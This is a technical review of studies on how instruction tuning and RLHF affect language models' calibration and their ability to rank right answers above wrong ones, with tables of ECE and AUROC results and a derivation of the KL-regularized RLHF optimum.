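Much of the evidence on tuned models comes from multiple-choice questions. The most common test is MMLU, which has more than 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Several studies use it to compare base models with their tuned versions. They mostly measure calibration error, which can rise without any change in AUROC.

### Calibration before and after tuning

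Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU and many other tests when the answer options were lettered. In a brief side experiment, the researchers tested assistants that Anthropic had trained from these models with RLHF and found them badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three tests.

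At a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.99 against a single rival falls to 0.86. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have sharpened the distributions in a similar way on each, much as lowering the temperature would. That would leave most of the ranking of questions by confidence intact, but Kadavath and colleagues gave no AUROC for these models. The inference is also loose, because a change of temperature can reorder questions that have more than two options. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, raising the temperature to 2.5 lowers the top probability to 0.36 on the first but leaves it at 0.50 on the second. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

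OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on MMLU after tuning than before. Calibration also differs greatly between commercial models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right on 93% and GPT-3.5 on only 55%.

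In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison of Meta's Llama and Llama 2 base models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic puzzles and sentiment classification. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Among the larger models, the accuracy gap shrank or even reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

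Part of what a letter's probability measures has nothing to do with the answer. A base model that sees a question without any solved examples may continue with something other than a letter. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ in two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \times \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

Here $F$ is the format in which the reply starts with one of the options. If a base model starts that way 30% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases, the probability of B is only 21%. To estimate the probability of $F$, the researchers wrote the options as "(A)" and "(B)" and measured the probability that the model's reply would start with an opening bracket.

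Five solved examples in the prompt taught the base models the format, and their confidence became well calibrated. The same examples barely changed the calibration of the tuned models, which already tended to reply with a letter and were overconfident with or without examples. So tuning had also changed how the models divided probability among the options. The probability of replying with a letter also matters for AUROC. If it varies from question to question, raw letter probabilities can rank a base model's answers badly even when its preferences among the options are informative. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one removes this problem.

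### Supervised fine-tuning or RLHF

He and colleagues also tracked two open training pipelines stage by stage. In AlpacaFarm, which starts from the 7-billion-parameter Llama, confidence on MMLU rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during RLHF. In Zephyr, which starts from a Mistral model of the same size, supervised fine-tuning left confidence unchanged, but DPO then raised it sharply. The supervised version of Mistral was the only tuned model that kept its base model's calibration.

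In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the damage to instruction fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama on equal-sized samples from two sets of instructions with replies: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. Fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed the gain. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model for three passes and saw no significant further rise in ECE.

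That null result may come from LoRA rather than from RLHF. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to save compute; it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their own fine-tuning experiments, LoRA limited the damage to calibration, and extra passes often moved ECE by only about 0.001. It also weakens the result that the preference rankings came from GPT-4 instead of people and that the experiment covered a single small model. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that RLHF "might not do further harm" to a model that has already been fine-tuned. AlpacaFarm's rising confidence, on the same base model, suggests that RLHF sometimes does further harm.

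Supervised fine-tuning alone can harm calibration, since Vicuna had no preference training and was still less well calibrated than Llama. Preference training can also harm calibration after a harmless fine-tuning stage, as it did in Zephyr. The two papers are compatible if the effect of each stage depends on its data and on how far training moves the weights. But both papers measured confidence and calibration, so neither shows which stage, if any, makes confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

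### Separating tuning from the chat template

People usually prompt base models with plain text and tuned models through a chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's replies. A comparison that prompts each model in its usual way therefore varies both the training and the prompt format.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the template on MMLU. It tested six recent base models with plain prompts, and their tuned versions both with plain prompts and with the template.

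| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
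| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7. Tuning is therefore the main cause of the increase, but its effect ranged from about 2 points in the larger Llama to 32 in the smaller Gemma.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE and Brier scores cover all four options of each question, but the values look too large for that. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 with the template, and at its accuracy of 58%, an average over all options could not exceed about 0.36. The scores probably cover only the chosen option. If so, an ECE of 0.42 at 58% accuracy means that the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.

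The researchers asked the models for their confidence using the probability of "True", a stated percentage and a seven-step verbal scale. The tuned models were still worse calibrated than their base models on all three. The researchers also showed the tuned models identical answers, once as the assistant's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Confidence averaged 16 points higher for the probability of "True" and 27 points higher for the verbal scale when the answer appeared as the model's own. An equal boost to right and wrong answers would not affect AUROC, but these averages don't show whether the boost was equal.

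Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, also found that tuning significantly worsened calibration. They tested 15 pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### AUROC in fourteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested whether a chat model's wrong answers get lower probabilities than its right ones. They used 14 chat models, two from OpenAI and twelve with open weights, and five datasets:

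- ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions
- HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text
- MMLU
- TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions
- WinoGrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to

The study used up to 6,000 questions from each dataset, 21,407 in total. Each model received every question in two phrasings, without solved examples.

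The models always picked the most probable next token. The researchers then searched each reply for the chosen letter and used the probability the model gave that letter when writing it as the confidence score. If the search found no answer, they marked the reply wrong and set its confidence to zero. This rule makes such errors trivial to detect, but it applied to only 0.3% of replies. Falcon 7B would have been an exception, because it often replied with only a full stop until the researchers removed a line break from the end of its prompt.

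Five datasets and two phrasings give ten AUROC values per model. Plaut and colleagues tested each value against 50% and counted it as significant if its p-value was below 0.0001. They set this strict limit because they ran 260 tests in all, including those on a second score. With that many tests, the usual limit of 0.05 would produce about 13 false positives even if the scores contained no information. To correct for this, 0.05 can be divided by 260, which gives 0.00019, so their limit is strict enough.

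| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC | Significant results out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 59.6% | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 60.1% | 6 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 63.5% | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% | 10 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 9 |
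| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 10 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 67.5% | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | 10 |

For the ten most accurate models, 99 of 100 results were significant. For the other four, only 20 of 40 were.

With enough questions, an AUROC only slightly above chance can be statistically significant without being useful. Mixtral's AUROC on WinoGrande was only 53.7%, yet it passed the significance test in both phrasings because the dataset supplied 6,000 questions. Llama 2 13B reached 57.9% on TruthfulQA but failed in both phrasings because that dataset has only 817 questions.

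Errors were hardest to detect on WinoGrande, where the average AUROC was 57.9%, compared with 66.6% to 71.9% on the other datasets. Models answered its questions about as accurately as HellaSwag's, averaging 59% against 58%. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the questions are designed to mislead models. In one example, Neil tells Craig that he has to take care of the child that day, and the model must work out who did it last time. GPT-4 Turbo still had an AUROC of 77.7% on this dataset.

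Across the 14 models, AUROC rises with accuracy (correlation $r = 0.83$), but calibration error is not significantly correlated with accuracy ($r = -0.21$, $p = 0.47$). Plaut and colleagues infer that as models improve, they will get better at ranking their answers but not at calibration. The evidence for the ranking claim is stronger. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 0.94 for the first correlation and about −0.67 to 0.36 for the second, so calibration might well improve with accuracy. Both intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, although several belong to the same family.

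A more accurate model doesn't always have a higher AUROC. Mixtral answers 69% of the questions correctly and has an AUROC of 61.6%, while Llama 3 8B answers 59% correctly and has an AUROC of 71.2%. SOLAR's AUROC of 59.9% is even lower for a model of its accuracy. When Plaut and colleagues used the chosen token's raw score, before the softmax step, SOLAR's AUROC rose to 65.2%. Mixtral's rose slightly, and those of the other ten open models fell. So SOLAR's raw scores contained some information about its errors that was missing from the order of its probabilities.

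Confidence scores also lose information when answers tie at the maximum probability. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

### Whether tuning loses part of the ranking

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information rather than erasing it. Their results do show that the better tuned models contain plenty of this information, enough that withholding low-probability answers helped in a follow-up test. But they tested no base models, so they cannot say how much information was there before tuning. The chat version of Llama 2 70B has an AUROC of 69.4%. Tuning did almost no harm if the base model scored 70%, but it destroyed more than 40% of the margin over chance if the base model scored 85%. Plaut and colleagues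 rely on Kadavath and colleagues for evidence about models before tuning, but that work studied different models and measured mainly their calibration on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between AUROC and accuracy doesn't show the effect of tuning either, since it compares different tuned models with one another.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of 12 models on a related task. The models came from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The test used true and false statements in eight languages, about 6,000 per language. AUROC here is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one.

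They used the probability of "True", both raw and rescaled against "False", and a score of their own that avoids asking for a verdict. For the latter, the model reads an introduction announcing a true statement, and the researchers record the probability $q_1$ that it gives to the statement $y$ as the continuation. They repeat this with an introduction announcing a false statement, which gives $q_0$. With $L$ the number of tokens in the statement, the confidence is

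$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y)}{L}\right)$$

where the fraction is an average over five wordings of the introductions. A fourth method, Gen-Z, makes the same kind of comparison but outputs only a yes or a no, so its ECE is just its error rate.

| Score | AUROC, base, plain prompt | AUROC, tuned, plain prompt | AUROC, tuned, chat template | ECE, base, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
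|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.542 | 0.203 | 0.317 | 0.499 |
| Probability of "True", rescaled | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.239 |
| Likelihood contrast | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.088 |
| Gen-Z (yes or no) | 0.635 | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.366 | 0.402 | 0.421 |

With the prompt held fixed, tuning lowered AUROC by 3 to 8 points for all four scores. The raw probability of "True" lost half its margin over chance, and the rescaled version lost about a ninth. The rescaled version's 3-point drop is the least certain of the four, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

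The chat template had a much larger effect on the rescaled score. It cut the tuned models' AUROC from 0.751 to 0.550, leaving less than a fifth of the base models' margin over chance on plain prompts. It also lowered the base models' AUROC, from 0.782 to 0.650. Comparing base models on plain prompts with tuned models on the template would therefore show a fall of 23 points, not all of which is due to training.

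Tuning improved the likelihood contrast's calibration but worsened its ranking, the reverse of the usual pattern. Half of the statements are true, and a constant confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, close to the tuned models' 0.24 on this measure. Their scores probably cluster near 0.5, which keeps ECE low without separating true statements from false ones.

Both versions of a model judge the same fixed set of true and false statements, so the drop in AUROC cannot come from a change in which answers are wrong, as it could if each version answered questions itself. However, judging a supplied statement is a different task from detecting one's own mistakes, and a model may do better at one than at the other. The figures are also averages over all 12 pairs and all eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, where every score separated true from false statements poorly. The loss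 for a particular model in English could therefore be larger or smaller.

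## Free-form answers from Llama 2 before and after RLHF

In ordinary use, a chat model writes its own answers rather than choosing from a list of options or judging a given statement, so uncertainty scores have to detect mistakes in what it wrote. In 2024, Tomani and colleagues tested such scores on free-form answers from Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. They concluded that RLHF preserves what they call "uncertainty awareness", the ability of the scores to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

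### Models, questions and grading

The experiments used the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which come in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The main results cover five datasets:

- TriviaQA, the trivia questions described earlier
- SciQA, which asks about scholarly knowledge
- CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage
- StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions with a hidden reasoning step, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop
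- GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems

Tomani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. This fuzzy match came close to human grading on TriviaQA but was too strict on SciQA, where it put accuracy at 65% and human graders put it at 77%. They don't report a comparison with human grading for the other three datasets, where the rule could be too lenient. A wrong solution to a maths problem may contain the right number in its working, and the word "know" could count as a match for "no".

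They compared semantic entropy, predictive entropy, negative log-likelihood and a count of hedge words. Their likelihood score is not normalized for length, and their semantic entropy is the unscaled average over groups.

### AUROC before and after tuning

Each cell gives the AUROC of the base model, then that of the tuned model.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | Negative log-likelihood | Hedge words |
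|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Average | 0.676 → 0.686 | 0.664 → 0.688 | 0.552 → 0.674 | 0.542 → 0.532 |

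On average, semantic entropy detected wrong answers about as well after RLHF as before, predictive entropy did slightly better, and negative log-likelihood did much better. Hedge words were barely better than chance both before and after.

Semantic entropy's average AUROC was stable after RLHF, but its AUROC on individual datasets changed a lot. It rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on CoQA, a loss of more than a quarter of its margin over chance on CoQA. Without StrategyQA, where the base model's score was almost useless, the average falls from 0.715 to 0.700 instead of rising.

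Tomani and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.018. Changes of 0.01 or 0.03 could then easily be noise, but changes of 0.11 probably could not. The data therefore support the claim that tuning did not consistently damage semantic entropy, but not the stronger claim that tuning left it unchanged on every task.

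On GSM8K, semantic entropy detected wrong answers worse than chance both before and after RLHF, so wrong answers tended to look slightly more certain than right ones. One possible reason is that the entailment model has to compare whole worked solutions and may put two correct ones in separate groups because their steps differ. The score would then reflect variety of method more than doubt about the result. The fuzzy grading may also have mislabelled some solutions. Because semantic entropy didn't usefully rank answers before RLHF, this dataset can't show whether RLHF preserves a useful ranking.

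The paper also doesn't make clear which model the table describes. The table doesn't give a model size, and it lists five datasets while the text mentions nine. An appendix figure compares the two 70-billion-parameter versions, and its caption describes the tuned model's advantage on negative log-likelihood as slight. That doesn't fit gains of 0.07 to 0.19, so the size of the improvement may depend on the model or the prompt.

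### Confidence, diversity and calibration

Tomani and colleagues also found that RLHF made the 70-billion-parameter model more confident, lowering its average predictive entropy and leaving fewer distinct meanings among its sampled answers.

This is not yet evidence of miscalibration, because a model's confidence should rise if it becomes more accurate. Showing that confidence had come to exceed accuracy would require comparing the two, for example with ECE or a Brier score. The paper reports no such comparison in its main text or appendices. The appendices cover accuracy after withholding answers, hedge words, unanswerable questions and the validity of the grading rules. The paper cites earlier work, including studies by Kadavath and colleagues and by He and colleagues, for the statement that RLHF worsens calibration.

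The paper's best-known message, that RLHF makes Llama 2 less calibrated but keeps its ranking intact, therefore combines two sets of experiments. The combination is plausible because He and colleagues found higher calibration error in Llama 2 Chat than in its base model. But they found this mainly on multiple-choice questions, while Tomani and colleagues measured AUROC on written answers, using other scores.

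### Why likelihood may have gained most

Negative log-likelihood was the weakest of the three probability-based scores in the base model. After tuning, its average was 0.674, within 0.014 of the averages for the two entropies, although it needs only one answer and they need several. Tomani and colleagues do not explain the gain.

The probability of a written answer depends on both what the model states and how it words it. Suppose an answer contains one name that decides whether it is correct, plus 20 other tokens. If a base model gives each of the other tokens a probability of 0.5, together they add 13.9 to the score. If tuning has taught the model a standard way of replying, and each now has a probability of 0.98, they add only 0.4. Differences in the name's probability are then much easier to see in the total.

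Average scores from another of the paper's experiments fit this explanation. On answerable questions that the models got wrong, the average negative log-likelihood was 25.3 for the base model and 11.2 for the tuned one. Tuning could have raised confidence in both right and wrong answers and still improved the ranking by removing variation unrelated to correctness.

Predictive entropy gained 0.024 on average and semantic entropy 0.010, compared with 0.122 for likelihood. These smaller gains also make sense, because predictive entropy already evens out some chance differences in wording by averaging over several answers, and semantic entropy merges answers that differ only in wording.

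Answer length may have contributed too. By the paper's formulas, predictive entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of the sampled answers, so its average should be similar to that of the likelihood score. But on the same questions, predictive entropy averaged 10.3 for the base model and 4.6 for the tuned one, less than half the likelihood figures. Either the answers scored for likelihood were longer than the sampled ones, or the researchers normalized the samples for length. In both cases, length would have distorted the likelihood score more than predictive entropy. The paper does not include a comparison with length-normalized likelihoods, which would test this.

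### Unanswerable questions

In a separate experiment, Tomani and colleagues used SelfAware, a dataset that pairs unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. One unanswerable question they give as an example is what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. AUROC here is the probability that a random unanswerable question gets a higher uncertainty score than a random answerable one, regardless of whether the model's answers were correct.

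| Score | Unanswerable vs. all answerable | Unanswerable vs. wrongly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.59 → 0.44 |
| Hedge words | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.72 |

This is almost the reverse of the result for wrong answers. Hedge words worked best and improved with tuning, while negative log-likelihood fell from 0.62 to slightly below chance.

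The hedge counts show why the same score can succeed on one task and fail on the other. The tuned model used an average of 4.79 hedge words on unanswerable questions, but only 1.92 on answerable questions it got wrong, which is hardly more than its average of 1.67 over all answerable questions. A user who took the absence of "perhaps" and "maybe" as a sign of correctness would miss most errors.

The likelihood score's AUROC may have fallen without the score losing information about errors. If a model replies that Einstein died long before the iPhone existed, a low uncertainty score is appropriate because the reply is correct. But this test counts that low score as a mistake, because the question is unanswerable. If tuning led Llama 2 to give such replies in a standard form, AUROC for answerability would fall even though the model's behavior had improved. The paper does not separate confident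 corrections from confident inventions, so this remains possible.

### Stated confidence in the first RLHF assistants

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested whether the confidence that RLHF-tuned models state is more accurate than the confidence implied by their answer probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions unrelated to SciQA.

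The researchers estimated an answer's probability as its share of ten sampled answers. Doubling the samples to 20 for GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve its calibration. The table compares this estimate with the probability a model stated alongside a single best guess. The last three columns give the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Area, TriviaQA | Area, SciQ | Area, TruthfulQA |
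|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sampled | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| GPT-3.5, stated | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| GPT-4, sampled | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 | 0.950 | 0.820 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4, stated | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.937 | 0.843 | 0.622 |
| Claude 1, sampled | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 | 0.915 | 0.786 | 0.418 |
| Claude 1, stated | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.411 |
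| Claude 2, sampled | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.409 | 0.882 | 0.762 | 0.319 |
| Claude 2, stated | 0.072 | 0.204 | 0.345 | 0.903 | 0.776 | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 Chat, sampled | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.707 | 0.407 |
| Llama 2 Chat, stated | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 | 0.793 | 0.648 | 0.502 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often lowered ECE further. On SciQ, it cut GPT-3.5's ECE to 0.065 and GPT-4's to 0.056. Having the model reason step by step did not help.

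Better calibration did not reliably mean better separation of right and wrong answers. Stated confidence had the higher area under the curve in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. For Llama 2 Chat on TriviaQA, having the model state its confidence as a number halved the expected calibration error (ECE) but lowered the area from 0.865 to 0.793.

Tian and colleagues' "AUC" is the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, not AUROC, so it depends on how many questions the model gets right. A value of 0.418 on TruthfulQA reflects many wrong answers and doesn't mean the ranking is worse than chance. The two methods can also choose different answers. The sampled method takes the most common of ten answers, which may be more accurate than a single guess and could explain part of its advantage for Llama 2. The paper reports no AUROC, so its results don't show which confidence score ranks answers better.

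It does contain one comparison with a base model, in which RLHF generally worsened both ECE and the area for the log probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. This is evidence of miscalibration on written answers for the model family that Tomani and colleagues tested. But the result is in tension with their conclusion, since their own version of the area stayed at 0.94 on TriviaQA and rose on SciQA. Differences in questions, grading or scores could explain the disagreement.

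### Evidence from newer models

Developers have long since replaced all the models in these two studies, and few studies compare newer base and tuned models on written answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on trivia and maths. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered without written reasoning were well calibrated on nearly every test, while many tuned models were overconfident. The study extends the usual calibration result from option letters to the meaning of written answers, but it does not measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

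*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that conflict with those from Llama 2. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, close to guessing, on tuned ones. The study used five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects.

Huang and colleagues report the AUROC figures while discussing confident errors, which they define as wrong answers with a length-normalized probability of at least 0.95. After tuning, the models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that produced them, the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Liu (2026) also found, in *The Alignment Tax*, that some newer tuned models give far less varied answers than their base models.

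The passage reports AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.51 without identifying the models or questions they cover. Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors. Even if semantic entropy ranked all of them as badly as possible, they could lower the AUROC over all questions by at most 0.16, but the reported drop is 0.27. So either semantic entropy also failed on many less confident errors, or the drop was measured on a narrower set of answers, such as those above 0.95. Such a set would be harder to rank because the researchers would have selected answers that look alike.

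The published counts can also be used to check how well the answer probabilities themselves detected wrong answers. The table splits the tuned models' answers by whether their probability reached 0.95. The last column gives the AUROC, calculated here from the counts, of a crude score that uses only this split.

| Model | ECE, base → tuned | Tuned accuracy at 0.95 or above | Tuned accuracy below 0.95 | AUROC of the split, tuned |
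|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 75% | 31% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 74% | 22% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 89% | 31% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 89% | 34% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 77% | 22% | 0.77 |

All five tuned models are badly overconfident, but even this two-level score separates right from wrong answers much better than chance. The full probabilities would normally do better because they also rank the answers within each group. So tuning did not erase the information in the answer probabilities, whatever its effect on semantic entropy.

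The counts do not show whether tuning reduced that information. Very few base-model answers reach 0.95, so splitting them there would understate how well their probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones. The models were also prompted differently. In a follow-up test, the tuned Mistral made 1,630 confident errors with its chat template and 864 with the base model's plain prompt. The base model made 63 with that plain prompt. The main comparison reports 1,366 for the tuned Mistral instead of 1,630, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

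Semantic entropy also detects wrong answers in at least one newer tuned model. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small tuned models on 200 TriviaQA questions and measured AUROCs of 0.691 for Llama 3.2 3B (95% interval 0.50 to 0.86) and 0.892 for Qwen2.5 3B (0.80 to 0.96). These estimates are rough because the models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly, but the Qwen result is still clearly better than chance. Without results for the base version, it can't show whether tuning made semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

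## How training changes confidence scores

Most comparisons of base and tuned models show worse calibration after tuning, but their results differ on how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The training objectives help explain these findings.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-option questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is

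$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest loss any fixed value can give. Training on this loss therefore tends to remove a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument to the meaning of written answers. They consider adjustments such as "whenever the most likely meaning has a probability of 70%, lower the probability of every wording of it". They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

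The theorem doesn't show that pretraining reaches this state, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that these adjustments are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own answers to grade-school maths problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step, their answers were harder to predict in advance, and the models were no longer well calibrated. They became underconfident on these problems. The most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

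Cross-entropy also rewards discrimination. If a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.509. A confidence of 0.7 on every question is equally well calibrated but gives a loss of 0.611.

These benefits depend on the loss on new questions, which can rise while the loss on the training data falls. That may be why, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, extra passes through small instruction sets usually harmed calibration, while longer pretraining on large, varied text improved it.

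### What a reward does to the odds

The penalty that keeps RLHF close to its starting model is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. For a question $x$, the objective to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

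where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best tuned model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

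For two answers $A$ and $B$ to the same question, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds between two answers shift by their reward gap divided by $\beta$. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward therefore changes nothing, as *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) notes.

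The formula does not tie an answer's probability to its accuracy, or even to how often people prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer $A$ to $B$. The standard training loss for reward models is lowest when $\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.7$, a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, then with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives $A$ a probability of 0.7, which matches the preference rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds shift by 8.5 and $A$ gets 0.9998.

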